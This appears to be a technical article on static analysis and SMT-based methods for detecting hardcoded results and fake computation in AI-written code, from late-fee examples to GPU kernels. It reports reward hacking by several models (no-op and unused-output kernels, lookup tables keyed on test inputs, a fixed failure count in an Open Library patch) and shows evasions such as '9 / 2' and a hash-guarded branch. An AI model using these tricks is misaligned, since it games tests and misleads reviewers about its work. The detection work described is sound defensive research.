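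The analysis counts a condition only if it helps select between values at a phi function. The Dennings' broader rules count it for every variable assigned inside the `if`. In one of the paper's examples, an `if` surrounds a whole loop. Its condition determines whether the loop runs, but not which value the loop counter takes next, so the analysis does not link the condition to the counter.

There are two versions of the analysis. The simpler one puts the whole program in one graph, where all calls to a function share the same nodes. This can hide a hardcoded result:

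```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    log(round_fee(days * daily_rate))
    return round_fee(4.5)
```

Both parameters reach `round_fee` through the first call and, because the calls share nodes, also appear to reach the result of the second. The other version summarizes each function and applies the summary separately to each call, so it finds that the returned fee depends on neither parameter. To build a summary, it searches from each argument in turn and checks whether the search reaches the function's result, which is the check needed to find hardcoded results.

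Scholz and colleagues measured both versions on nine programs, of which the table shows four:

| Program | Lines of code | Time, one graph | Time, summaries | Instructions that depend on user input, one graph | The same, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sendmail | 179,753 | 6.51 s | 71.01 s | 75.5% | 66.5% |
| httpd | 103,066 | 5.02 s | 8.95 s | 85.1% | 77.7% |
| perlbmk | 85,464 | 3.28 s | 2,018.19 s | 75.8% | 73.4% |
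| pppd | 27,048 | 0.24 s | 0.64 s | 60.7% | 42.1% |

The summaries made the results more precise, but for perlbmk, a benchmark based on the Perl interpreter, they took more than 33 minutes. Scholz and colleagues attribute this to the number of global variables the analysis had to consider. The percentages are probably too high, because the analysis made worst-case assumptions about C library functions for which it had no descriptions.

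These figures show that following conditions was practical in 2008, on programs far larger than a typical change by an AI agent. We cannot infer from them how many hardcoded functions the analysis would find, because Scholz and colleagues counted dependence on input to the whole program, not on each function's parameters.

### What existing analysers offer

In Hermann and colleagues' survey of papers published up to the end of 2024, taint analysis is much more common than the alternatives. Of the 246 analysers, 169 use dataflow analysis (mostly taint analysis), 16 use program slicing and 8 use dependence analysis. An analyser can appear in more than one group.

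The label "dependence analysis" probably leaves out some relevant tools. The survey lists a 2008 analyser for C and C++ by Scholz and colleagues under dataflow and control flow analysis, although their method calculates dependence. A reviewer who wants to know whether a tool follows conditions therefore has to check more than its category.

Most of the 246 would also be hard to adapt to this question. In 240 of the papers, the checks are part of the analyser's own source code, so a user cannot simply name new sources and sinks. Only four analysers let users write checks as queries. Fifty-three of the analysers follow data only within a single procedure and ignore or approximate calls to others, which is enough for the logging version of `late_fee` but not for one that gets its fee from a helper function. Only six support Python, compared with 99 for C and C++ and 86 for Java.

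## What happens when the constant passes through plausible-looking computation?

Backward tracing and taint analysis follow which variables feed which expressions, but they don't work out any values. A constant that passes through a calculation can therefore look like a computed result. Cousot's two-line example shows how:

```python
y = x
y = y - x
```

After the first line, `y` depends on `x`. The second line reads both variables, so under syntactic dependence the new `y` depends on the old `y` and on `x`. Chaining the two steps implies that the final `y` depends on `x`, although it is always 0.

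The analysis makes this mistake because it records after the first line that `y` depends on `x`, but not that the two are equal. Linear equality analysis, a method from 1976, does record that they are equal. Let $x_0$ be the starting value of `x`. After the first line, the analysis has $x = x_0$ and $y = x_0$. The second line then gives $y = x_0 - x_0 = 0$, so `y` does not depend on the starting value.

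Cousot suggests running a dependence analysis and a value analysis side by side, as a reduced product. At an assignment, the dependence analysis normally adds every variable in the expression, but it can add none if the value analysis shows that the expression is constant. Similarly, if both branches of an `if` assign `X` to `L`, the value analysis finds that `L` equals the starting value of `X` either way, so the dependence analysis can ignore the condition.

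How much this helps depends on the value analysis. The next four versions of `late_fee` all return 4.5 for any whole number of days, and each needs a different method.

### A real calculation that never runs

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    use_formula = False
    fee = 4.5
    if use_formula:
        fee = days * daily_rate
    return fee
```

The function contains the correct formula, so a reviewer who skims the code may approve it. Backward tracing counts both parameters as dependencies because the multiplication assigns `fee` and `fee` reaches the return.

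Constant propagation is enough to settle this one. Compilers use it to find variables that have the same value on every run. Wegman and Zadeck, in *Constant Propagation with Conditional Branches* (1991), describe four versions of it, all of which give each variable one of three kinds of value:

- Top ($\top$) means that the analysis has found nothing yet, so the variable may still turn out to be constant.
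- A constant, such as 4.5, means that the variable has had only this value so far.
- Bottom ($\bot$) means that the analysis cannot guarantee a constant.

These form a lattice of three levels, with top above all the constants and bottom below them. Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis combines their values as follows, where $v$ is any value and $c$ and $c'$ are different constants:

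$$\top \sqcap v = v \qquad c \sqcap c = c \qquad c \sqcap c' = \bot \qquad \bot \sqcap v = \bot$$

A value can only move down the lattice, so it changes at most twice. The analysis therefore always finishes, even when the program contains loops.

The simplest version assumes that either branch of an `if` could run. Parameters start at bottom because a caller can pass anything, so `days * daily_rate` is also bottom. After the `if`, the analysis combines 4.5 from one path with bottom from the other and gets bottom.

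Conditional constant propagation starts at the top of the function and follows an edge in the control flow graph only after finding that the program could take it. Since `use_formula` is `False`, the analysis never follows the edge to the multiplication. Only 4.5 reaches the return, so the result depends on neither parameter. Wegman and Zadeck's version may miss some constants, but every constant it reports is constant on all runs.

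The same rules distinguish two functions that a taint tool treats alike. If both branches of `if days > 30` assign 4.5, the combined value is 4.5, but if one assigns 4.5 and the other 9, the combined value is bottom.

Some operators have a known result even when one operand is bottom. Wegman and Zadeck give the example of "false and anything", which is always false, so adding `and days > 0` to the condition above would not prevent the analysis from finding the constant. A similar rule for multiplying by zero would show that `return 4.5 + 0 * days` always returns 4.5, at least when `days` is a whole number. Without that rule, the analysis treats the product as bottom.

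Constant propagation has a blind spot, because it looks at each variable separately:

```python
if days > 30:
    base, extra = 3.0, 1.5
else:
    base, extra = 1.5, 3.0
return base + extra
```

The sum is 4.5 on both paths. But `base` is 3 on one path and 1.5 on the other, so it becomes bottom where the paths meet, and so does `extra`. The analysis then adds two unknown values and misses the constant. Following each path separately to the end would avoid this, but course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2008) call that "prohibitively expensive" and give constant propagation as a problem where merging values where paths meet loses precision.

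### A term that cancels out

An analysis of linear equalities solves the `base` and `extra` example. Where paths meet, it keeps the equations that hold on all of them, and `base + extra = 4.5` holds on both. It also settles a `late_fee` version of Cousot's example:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    end_day = days + 3
    days_late = end_day - days
    return 1.5 * days_late
```

The names suggest a calculation of how late the book is, but `days_late` is always 3. The analysis finds this in three steps:

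| Line | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| `end_day = days + 3` | `end_day` = `days` + 3 |
| `days_late = end_day - days` | `days_late` = (`days` + 3) − `days` = 3 |
| `return 1.5 * days_late` | result = 4.5 |

Constant propagation gets nowhere here, because `days` is bottom and so is everything calculated from it.

Linear equalities can also reveal an ignored parameter when the result is not constant. If the last line were `return daily_rate + days_late`, the analysis would find that the result is `daily_rate + 3`. It could then report that `days` does not affect the result, even though the function reads `days` twice.

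The method covers only sums in which each variable is multiplied by a fixed number. It treats a product of two variables, such as `days * daily_rate`, as an unknown number. If the program stores the product in a variable and later subtracts that variable from itself, the unknown still cancels. If the program calculates the product twice, the analysis may treat the results as two unrelated unknowns. Cousot's subtraction rule helps when the two expressions are identical, by treating their difference as depending on nothing. But it wouldn't cover `days * daily_rate - daily_rate * days`, because the two products are written in a different order.

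### A result squeezed between two limits

Many libraries charge a minimum late fee and also cap the total. The next version appears to do both:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    return max(4.5, min(4.5, days * daily_rate))
```

The minimum and the cap are the same, so the calculation has no effect. Interval analysis, which tracks the lowest and highest value an expression can have, is enough to show this. For two expressions with ranges $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$, the rule for `min` is

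$$\min([a, b],\, [c, d]) = [\min(a, c),\, \min(b, d)]$$

and the rule for `max` has the same form. Working from the inside out:

| Expression | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| `days * daily_rate` | −∞ | ∞ |
| `min(4.5, days * daily_rate)` | −∞ | 4.5 |
| `max(4.5, min(4.5, days * daily_rate))` | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only one value remains, so the function is constant. The analysis shows this without using any information about the product. With a cap of 20, it would find a range from 4.5 to 20, which doesn't show whether the output depends on the input.

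Whether an analyser reports a constant can depend on the range it assumes for the inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of `relu(x-2)`, where `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. The function comes from KernelBench, a set of tasks in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. If the tests draw `x` from between 0 and 1, then `x - 2` is always negative and the result is always 0. An analyser that assumed this range would report a constant, although the function returns 1 when `x` is 3. The constant results from the limited inputs, as it does when CLion reports on a function that has only one caller.

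The other function, `mean(softmax(x))`, is constant for lists of a given length. `softmax` turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so their mean is 1 divided by the length of the list. Interval analysis finds only that the mean lies between 0 and 1. To do better, an analyser would need a built-in rule about `softmax`.

### A remainder that is always zero

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
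    return 4.5 + (days * (days + 1)) % 2
```

`% 2` gives the remainder after division by 2. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the remainder is 0.

None of the methods above detects that the fee is constant. Interval analysis only narrows the remainder to between 0 and 1 and the fee to between 4.5 and 5.5. Linear equalities can't express the product. Even an analysis that tracks whether numbers are odd or even fails if it treats each number separately, because it finds that `days` and `days + 1` could each be odd or even, but not that exactly one of them is even.

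An SMT solver can settle this. It takes a set of formulas with unknowns and looks for values that make them all true. Here we ask it for a value of `days` that gives a nonzero remainder. If `days` is a 64-bit number, the solver can work with its individual bits. The last bits of `days` and `days + 1` always differ, so one of them is 0, and so is the last bit of their product. Therefore, no value of `days` gives a nonzero remainder.

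The table shows the fee each method would find in all four versions, assuming that each method skips branches it can prove will never run:

| Version | Conditional constant propagation | Linear equalities | Intervals | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch that never runs | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cancelled term | unknown | 4.5 | unknown | 4.5 |
| Equal limits | unknown | unknown | 4.5 | 4.5 |
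| Remainder | unknown | unknown | 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 |

### Asking a solver for two different results

The two-run check makes two copies of the function, gives them different values of `days` and the same rate, and uses the solver to search for a case in which the results differ. Unlike the question about the remainder, it doesn't require someone to notice the suspicious expression first. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, used this two-copy idea to prove noninterference.

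In SMT-LIB, a language that many solvers accept, the query for the remainder version is:

```text
(declare-const days1 Int)
(declare-const days2 Int)
(declare-const rate Real)

(define-fun fee ((days Int) (r Real)) Real
  (+ 4.5 (to_real (mod (* days (+ days 1)) 2))))

(assert (not (= (fee days1 rate) (fee days2 rate))))
(check-sat)
```

The first three lines declare the unknowns. `define-fun` translates the function, with each operator written before its operands. `assert` requires the two fees to differ, and `check-sat` runs the solver to search for a solution. The query expresses the definition of dependence in a form a solver can process, and it has three possible answers.

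If the solver finds no solution, it prints `unsat`. This proves that changing `days` never changes the fee, whatever the rate, provided that the translation matches the real function.

**A solution**, printed as `sat`, comes with values for the unknowns. For the correct product, the solver might return 3 and 4 days at a rate of 1.5. These values show that the fee depends on `days`, and a reviewer can confirm this by calling the real function with each day count at that rate. If the two calls return the same fee, the translation was wrong. The solver might also choose an impossible value such as −2 days, so it is sensible to require both day counts to be at least 0.

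**Unknown** means the solver stopped without an answer, often because it ran out of time. The fee may or may not depend on `days`, so a tool should never treat this result as proof of independence. The query above can return this result because `Int` allows whole numbers of any size, and no method can solve every problem that involves multiplying such numbers. Declaring the days as 64-bit numbers leaves a finite number of cases, though there may still be too many to check in the time available.

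The query covers only `days`. To check `daily_rate`, the reviewer swaps the roles and uses one value of `days` with two rates.

If a function contains conditions, a tool can work out a formula for each path and compare the paths in pairs. Take `return 4.5 if days < 30 else days * daily_rate`. Two calls that take the first path both return 4.5. If the calls take different paths, a solver can find inputs that produce different outputs, such as 3 and 40 days at a daily rate of 1.5. The number of pairs grows quickly. Ten separate `if` statements can produce 1,024 paths and more than half a million pairs.

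Copying the function also makes it possible to use tools that can only reason about one run at a time:

```python
def check(days1, days2, rate):
    assert late_fee(days1, rate) == late_fee(days2, rate)
```

Each run of `check` executes `late_fee` twice. Any verifier that proves the assertion never fails has proved that the fee ignores `days`.

Barthe and colleagues proposed the two-run check because the usual security checks, which assign each variable a fixed security level, reject some harmless programs, such as one that stores a secret in its output variable and then overwrites that variable with 0. Backward tracing also handles that case correctly, but the two-run check compares results directly, so in principle it gives neither false alarms nor misses, although the solver may fail to reach a result in practice.

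### When zero times a number is not zero

So far the number of days has been a whole number. Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which include positive and negative infinity and a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results. Zero times infinity is one of those undefined results. This affects one of the simplest hardcoded functions:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
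    return 4.5 + 0 * days
```

The function returns 4.5 when `days` is 3 and NaN when `days` is infinity, so strictly speaking the fee depends on `days`. A compiler that follows the floating-point standard must not replace `0 * days` with 0 unless it can rule out infinity and NaN, and a value analysis that made this replacement without ruling them out would be unsound. Cousot's example has the same problem, because infinity minus infinity is also NaN.

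In Python, even the order of the arguments can matter. `max(4.5, min(4.5, x))` returns 4.5 when `x` is NaN, but `max(min(x, 4.5), 4.5)` returns NaN. Both functions keep their first argument unless a later one is smaller (for `min`) or larger (for `max`), and every `<` or `>` comparison with NaN is false.

Rounding can also make the output depend on the input when the input is an ordinary number. If the cancelled-term version receives the floating-point number $10^{20}$ as `days`, adding 3 changes nothing, because floating-point numbers of that size are thousands apart. Both `days_late` and the fee are then 0.

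NaN can also make the two-run check give the wrong result. Under the floating-point standard, NaN is not equal to itself, so the Python assertion above can fail even when both calls receive the same arguments. In SMT-LIB, the check needs `=`, which treats NaN as equal to itself, rather than `fp.eq`, which follows the standard.

One way to avoid these problems is to restrict the query to realistic inputs, such as 0 to 10,000 days. `0 * days` is then always zero, so the solver can prove that the fee ignores `days`.

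Another approach is to reason about exact real numbers and ignore rounding, infinity and NaN. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check AI-written GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, by proving that a new kernel and a trusted one compute the same function on real numbers. Comparing floating-point results directly would reject many correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

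Exact arithmetic also suits a search for hardcoded results, because a reviewer wants to know whether the fee itself, rather than its rounding error, depends on the number of days. But a compiler can't simplify the code just because a proof holds for real numbers. Programmers can permit such changes with "fast-math" options. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues explain that these let the compiler reorder additions or replace a division with a multiplication. In common compilers, the options also let it assume that infinity and NaN never occur.

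A kernel by GPT-5.5 for calculating running products along rows of 32,768 numbers relied on the inputs being finite. It filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped working on a row as soon as the product reached exactly zero. This shortcut is valid for finite numbers, since every later product is also zero. But if infinity or NaN comes later in the row, the correct result is NaN and the kernel returns zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the kernel among the reward hacks that survived its extra tests. A team whose data could never contain infinity or NaN might reasonably call it an optimisation.

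### Fake work in GPU kernels

Models that write GPU kernels have produced computation that only looks useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, February 2026) describes training GPT-5 for this task. The model received a program written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and had to write a faster version with its own kernels in the language Triton. Training rewarded correct output and speed.

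Tehrani and colleagues identified six ways in which the model gained reward without doing this. In one, the "no-op kernel", the code runs Triton kernels that leave their input unchanged:

```python
zeros = torch.zeros_like(x)
x = triton_add(x, zeros)
ones = torch.ones_like(y)
y = triton_multiply(y, ones)
```

In another, the "unused output", the code runs a kernel and ignores the result:

```python
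fc_input, state = self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))
fc_output = triton_matmul_bias(fc_input, self.fc.weight, self.fc.bias)
return state[1]
```

PyTorch's own `lstm` operation produces everything this function returns. The kernel's result, `fc_output`, goes nowhere.

These results depend on the input and can be entirely correct, because PyTorch calculates them, so they are not hardcoded. The model's purported work is fake. This is hidden in the same way as in `4.5 + 0 * days`, by an operation that includes the right variables but has no effect.

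Tehrani and colleagues used two checks. The first is a static reachability analysis, which locates the kernels in the syntax tree, then starts at the program's entry point and traces every name it finds to the matching function or class. If the analysis reaches no kernel, the submission gets no reward. Submissions that pass go to a second GPT-5 model, which acts as a judge. The judge's prompt describes the known hacks, but the judge can also flag a hack of an unknown kind.

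The paper doesn't break the detections down by check, but the reachability rule shows which hacks it can catch. The last column lists analyses that could expose the others:

| Hack | What the code does | Caught by reachability? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | calls the PyTorch operation directly | yes, if it mentions no kernel | – |
| Forgotten kernel | defines a kernel but never calls it | yes, if it mentions no other kernel | – |
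| Ghost optimisation | calls the kernel in a branch that never runs | no | conditional constant propagation |
| Unused output | discards the kernel's result | no | tracing backwards from the return |
| No-op kernel | adds zeros or multiplies by ones | no | value analysis with rules for adding 0 and multiplying by 1 |
| Identity kernel | copies a finished result | no | a proof that the kernel's output equals its input |

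Reachability misses the ghost optimisation because it follows names and ignores conditions. In the paper's example, the condition `self._ext is None` is always true, so the kernel in the `else` branch never runs. Constant propagation could show this only if it also tracked the value of `_ext` from when the program creates the object.

An analyser would have to look inside `triton_add` and `triton_copy` to catch the no-op and identity kernels. Tehrani and colleagues instead left such cases to the judge. Their paper shows that these hacks happen, but it gives no counts for any of the six and no error rate for the judge.

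*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found hacking in about 10% of the code that AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write kernels, produced for KernelBench's simplest tasks. AutoTriton's training gave no reward to code without the label that marks a Triton kernel, but a model can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. *TritonRL* (2025) likewise found that syntax checks miss subtler hacks, such as handing the computation back to PyTorch.

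Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels started when the program ran, and marked a submission as incorrect if none did. This catches forgotten kernels and ghost optimisations, but it can't catch no-op kernels, identity kernels or unused outputs, because in those cases the kernel does run.

A kernel can also do nothing. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench tasks and kept only those that passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the 100 were empty, and were found because they never accessed the chip's memory.

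Sometimes, though, a constant is the correct output. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose reference programs always return zero. One replaces every positive number with 0, then limits the results to between 0 and 1, which leaves only 0. Interval analysis would prove this. Another, whose code Sakana AI has published, reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the row's mean. The mean of a single number is that number, so the two cancel to zero. The third adjusts groups of numbers so that each group has a mean of zero, then calculates the overall mean, which is also zero.

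GPT-5.5 recognised all three and submitted code that returned zeros and ran 34 to 235 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks from the benchmark but blamed the task descriptions, not the model. A proof that these submissions ignore their input would be correct but would not reveal a fault, because the intended function ignores its input too.

### Why no method settles every case

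Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a limit on all these methods. It applies to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide such a property for every program. Whether a function ignores a parameter is one of these properties, and a variation on `late_fee` shows why it can't be decided:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
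    if stops_within(program, days):
        return days * daily_rate
    return 4.5
```

`stops_within` runs some other program for at most `days` steps and returns whether it has finished. If that program stops, the fee depends on `days`, because a large enough number of days leads to the real calculation. If the program runs forever, the fee is always 4.5. A tool that could always determine whether `late_fee` depends on `days` could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

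The theorem rules out a perfect tool, but it still allows one that is right about nearly all the functions people write. Programmers are unlikely to write a late-fee function like this by accident. Three other limits matter more in ordinary code.

The first is code the tool can't examine. If `late_fee` calls a function from an external package, the solver needs a description of what that function does. Without one, the tool can assume only that equal arguments give equal results. A proof of independence is still valid if that assumption holds, but a "solution" may rely on behaviour the real function never shows. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues ran into this in their proofs. Of the 14 kernels they took through the whole process, 11 passed. Two failed because they used low-level operations that the proof tool had no description for. In the third, the model had replaced an exponential with an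 approximation, which is not the same function on real numbers.

Loops are another everyday problem. A solver needs a formula of limited length, so tools often write out a fixed number of rounds. Take this version:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    paid, owed = 0, 9
    for _ in range(days):
        paid = paid + 1
        owed = owed - 1
    return (paid + owed) / 2
```

If the tool writes out 30 rounds of the loop, "no solution" proves only that the fee is the same for up to 30 days. An analysis that tracks linear equalities can prove it for any number of days. Before the loop, `paid` is 0 and `owed` is 9, and after one round they are 1 and 8, so `paid + owed = 9` in both cases. Another round leaves the equation true, so it always holds and the fee is always 4.5. Because an analysis that needs less computation can succeed where a solver's query covers only some cases, it makes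 sense to try such analyses first and combine their results.

A solver can also run out of time on long functions with many conditions and multiplications, even if their author had nothing to hide. Full correctness proofs take longer still. The median for the 14 kernels was 143 minutes per kernel, and AI agents spent most of that time writing specifications and proofs. Those proofs show that two programs compute the same function, which is usually much harder than showing that a short function ignores one parameter.

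An author can also cause a time-out on purpose:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    if sha256(str(days)).startswith("0" * 16):
        return days * daily_rate
    return 4.5
```

Suppose `sha256` returns a 64-character code for any text. A given number of days has about a one in $2^{64}$ chance of producing a code that starts with 16 zeros, so in practice every borrower pays 4.5. To find an exception, the solver would have to work backwards from the code to the text, which the designers of SHA-256 set out to make infeasible. A solver can detect the constant in the remainder version, but it is also hard to imagine an honest reason for writing that version.

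The hacks that researchers have described are much simpler. Backward tracing or basic value analysis can detect added zeros, discarded results and real work placed in a branch that never runs, provided the tool can examine the functions involved. The reported hacks may be simple partly because simple tricks are the easiest to notice. A model that recognised three disguised zeros in KernelBench could probably also construct one. If a solver can't decide whether the output of a ten-line late-fee function depends on the number of days, a reviewer should read the function.

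## Can these methods find hardcoded answers in code that does use its input?

Checks for independence cannot find answers that a function looks up in a table of test cases, because the function's result depends on its input. Other checks can find some of this code by comparing its constants with those in the tests, examining each branch and output field separately, or bounding how much each input can change the result. Most of their reports need a reviewer's judgement, because legitimate code also contains constants and special cases.

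Here is a lookup table for the late fee, written as conditions:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    if (days, daily_rate) == (3, 1.5):
        return 4.5
    if (days, daily_rate) == (4, 1.5):
        return 6.0
    return 0
```

Like the dictionary version shown earlier, this function depends on both parameters, so the two-run check quickly finds a witness for each.

The same thing happens with any table of this kind. Suppose a function returns stored answers for a finite set of inputs and a fixed value $c$ for all others, and at least one stored answer differs from $c$. Changing one parameter of that answer's input to a value that appears nowhere in the table changes the result to $c$, so the result depends on that parameter. This holds for every parameter the table uses as a key, provided the parameter can take more values than the table lists. A more precise analyser therefore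 doesn't help, because even a perfect one would find that both parameters matter.

A taint tool that ignores conditions does report this function, because nothing copies either parameter into the result. But it also reports the correct `status` function, which chooses between "late" and "on time". Both functions select a stored value instead of calculating one. A reviewer could list all such functions by running a taint tool twice, once following conditions and once ignoring them, and comparing the reports. The list would include lookup tables written as conditions, along with every correct function that picks a label.

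Ordinary checks can catch some tables because their keys leave out a parameter. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reproduces a small Qwen model's answer to an exercise from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The function should combine a list and a string into a tuple. The model's version only compares the list with two fixed lists and returns a prewritten tuple for each. For example, if the list holds the words "WEB" and "is", the function returns those two words followed by "best", whatever the string is. This passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The function never reads the string, so an unused-parameter rule would report that parameter. The function would avoid the report if it also checked that the string was "best" before returning that tuple.

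*Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) raises the concern that frustrated programming students may list all the test cases in an if-else statement. The grading system it describes can tell students when their code has many more paths than it needs. A long if-else chain would stand out on that measure, but a dictionary with the same entries would not, because looking up a key adds no paths.

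### Matching literals against the tests

The answers in a lookup table usually appear in the tests as well, so a reviewer can search for the overlap. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe an AI agent that audits code changes after they have passed a benchmark's tests, about a third of which turned out to violate the task's requirements. The agent's instructions, published in October 2026, include a check for hardcoded expectations. The agent extracts the literals from the change, meaning the numbers and pieces of text written directly in the code. It then intersects them with the literals in the tests:

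$$M = L_{\text{change}} \cap L_{\text{tests}}$$

Finally, it judges each match in $M$. According to the instructions, common constants such as 0, empty text and standard error messages are usually benign, but exact expected outputs, unexplained checksums and values specific to the test data are not.

Suppose the library has two tests, `late_fee(0, 1.5) == 0` and `late_fee(3, 1.5) == 4.5`, and an agent submits this:

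```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    if days <= 0 or daily_rate <= 0:
        return 0
    return 4.5
```

The result depends on both parameters, so an independence check has nothing to report. The change contains the literals 0 and 4.5, the tests contain 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the intersection is 0 and 4.5:

| Match | Where it occurs in the tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | days and expected fee for a book returned on time | benign, since a correct function could include the same condition |
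| 4.5 | expected fee for three days at 1.5 | telling, since nothing in the task mentions a fee of 4.5 |

The second judgement depends on the task description, because the same line would be correct if the library had asked for a flat fee of 4.5.

An agent can avoid the match by writing `return 9 / 2`. The function still returns 4.5, but the change now contains the constants 0, 9 and 2, and only 0 occurs in the tests. A tool can catch this by evaluating constant expressions before comparing them, as constant propagation does. It would then compare the computed 4.5 with the 4.5 in the tests.

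Other ways around the check are harder to block. A function that reads the test file when it runs needs no stored answers. The C compiler from SpecBench used a table whose keys were hashes of the test programs, so the keys would match nothing in the tests, although the stored outputs might. An agent can also copy an answer from a worked example in the task description, which the check can catch only if the reviewer adds the description's examples to $L_{\text{tests}}$.

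The instructions include a separate check for special-casing, where a chain of conditions matches exactly the inputs that the tests use and every other input gets a general but wrong answer. Here the matching literals are inputs, such as the 3 and 1.5 in the first condition of the lookup table. If the agent finds such a chain, it should change one of the inputs slightly and see whether the function still works.

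### How often a match is right

Published figures for the precision of literal matching (the share of matches that are real hardcoding) are hard to find. Yao and colleagues measured the performance of their audit as a whole, so their figures don't show how many literal matches the agent dismissed.

A related check suggests that the share of matches that are real could be low. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a two-stage check for agents that copy or download a program they were told to rewrite from scratch. A first pass searches the code for suspicious text patterns, and Claude Sonnet 5 then judges each run. According to the judge's instructions, most of the first pass's matches will be false positives, which the designers accepted so that it would miss as little as possible.

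Requiring a second condition should reduce the false alarms. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers from the original data. GPT-5.4-mini then read their scripts and looked for numbers that appeared in the output as statistical results but were not computed from the dataset. A constant that only sets a threshold in a real calculation would not count. The audit classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. The runs classed as not clean had lower average grades, so hardcoding did not appear to help, but this doesn't show how many of the 42 were classed correctly.

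A literal in a GPU kernel can match the test set-up and still be legitimate. In a KernelBench task with 64 output channels, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop with a fixed bound of 64. The fixed bound lets the compiler write out all 64 iterations in advance and keep the intermediate values in fast storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Given more than 64 channels, it would silently ignore the extra ones, and two AI judges independently called it a hack. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because programmers routinely write kernels for one size. Of the six kernels that both judges flagged, Zhang and colleagues counted four as genuine hacks and two as legitimate specialisation. Six cases are too few to estimate precision, and the judges read whole programs instead of matching literals.

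The boundary is no clearer for ordinary code. The prompt that Gabor and colleagues gave their AI judge lists "returning specific outputs for known test inputs" as reward hacking, but it lists recognising a pattern in the input and returning a precomputed answer as a potentially legitimate shortcut. A chess program does this when it uses a table of opening moves.

### One failed deletion, however many there were

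Matching literals is least useful when the hardcoded value is a common number. Yao and colleagues describe such a case from Open Library, the Internet Archive's online book catalogue. The task came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software.

Open Library stores readers' notes on books and identifies each note by username, work and edition. The program sometimes has to move notes from one work to another. If the reader already has a note on the same edition under the new work, the two notes would have the same identifier, which the database doesn't allow. The task was to stop the program from losing notes in such conflicts and to make it return counts of the records changed, the records deleted and the deletions that failed.

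The reference solution first tries to move all the notes together. If that causes a conflict, it moves them one at a time, leaving each conflicting note in place and counting it as a failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol's patch returned a fixed count instead. The published description corresponds to something like this simplified version:

```python
try:
    changed = move_all(notes, new_work)
except UniqueViolation:          # at least one conflict
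    return {"rows_changed": 0, "rows_deleted": 0, "failed_deletes": 1}
return {"rows_changed": changed, "rows_deleted": 0, "failed_deletes": 0}
```

After a conflict, the database undoes the whole update and the function reports one failure. The benchmark's test had exactly one note to move and one conflicting note, so the patch gave the right answer. The table adds a second case, with two conflicting notes and one that could move freely:

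| | One conflict, correct | One conflict, patch | Two conflicts and one free note, correct | Same case, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Records deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed deletions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The patch had another fault that doesn't show in its return value. The program's helper function for moving notes one at a time deleted conflicting notes. The patch didn't change that function, so any code that called it could still lose readers' notes.

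Yao and colleagues confirmed the faults with three new tests. One varies the number of conflicts and requires the count to match. Another mixes a conflict with a note that can move, and the last calls the helper directly. The patch fails all three tests, which the reference solution passes.

Yao and colleagues caution that the literal 1 is "not proof of deliberate gaming". The task description mentions recording "one failure" in its example of a conflict and asks that the notes stay completely unchanged, which a reader could take as permission to undo the whole update and report a single failure. The evidence of a real departure from the task comes from the other two tests. They make no claim about what the model intended or whether it knew about the hidden tests. The patch didn't tamper with any test, and tampering would have had no effect because the benchmark restores its own test file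 before running it.

### Branch by branch and field by field

An analysis of the whole return value finds nothing wrong with the Open Library patch, because the returned record differs between updates with and without a conflict. Literal matching finds the 1, but a judge would probably dismiss it as a common constant, and many magic-number rules exempt it.

An analyser that traces backwards from the return can easily check one field at a time by starting with the expression for that field instead of the whole record. For `{"fee": 4.5, "days": days}`, this shows that the fee depends on nothing. In the Open Library patch, however, `failed_deletes` is 0 when there is no conflict and 1 when there is, so it depends on the notes. Only `rows_deleted` never varies, and its value is correct because the program should never delete a note.

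The analyser also has to separate the branches. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that lead to a particular return statement, and $f_k(x)$ the value of field $k$ for input $x$. The field is constant on that branch if

$$\forall x, x' \in R:\; f_k(x) = f_k(x')$$

Conditional constant propagation has this information at each return statement and loses it only when it combines the branches, because it merges 0 and 1 into "not a constant". A tool that reported the values before combining them would show that all three fields are constant whenever there is a conflict. A reviewer could then decide which fields should vary. A count of failures should vary, because the conflict branch handles any number of notes.

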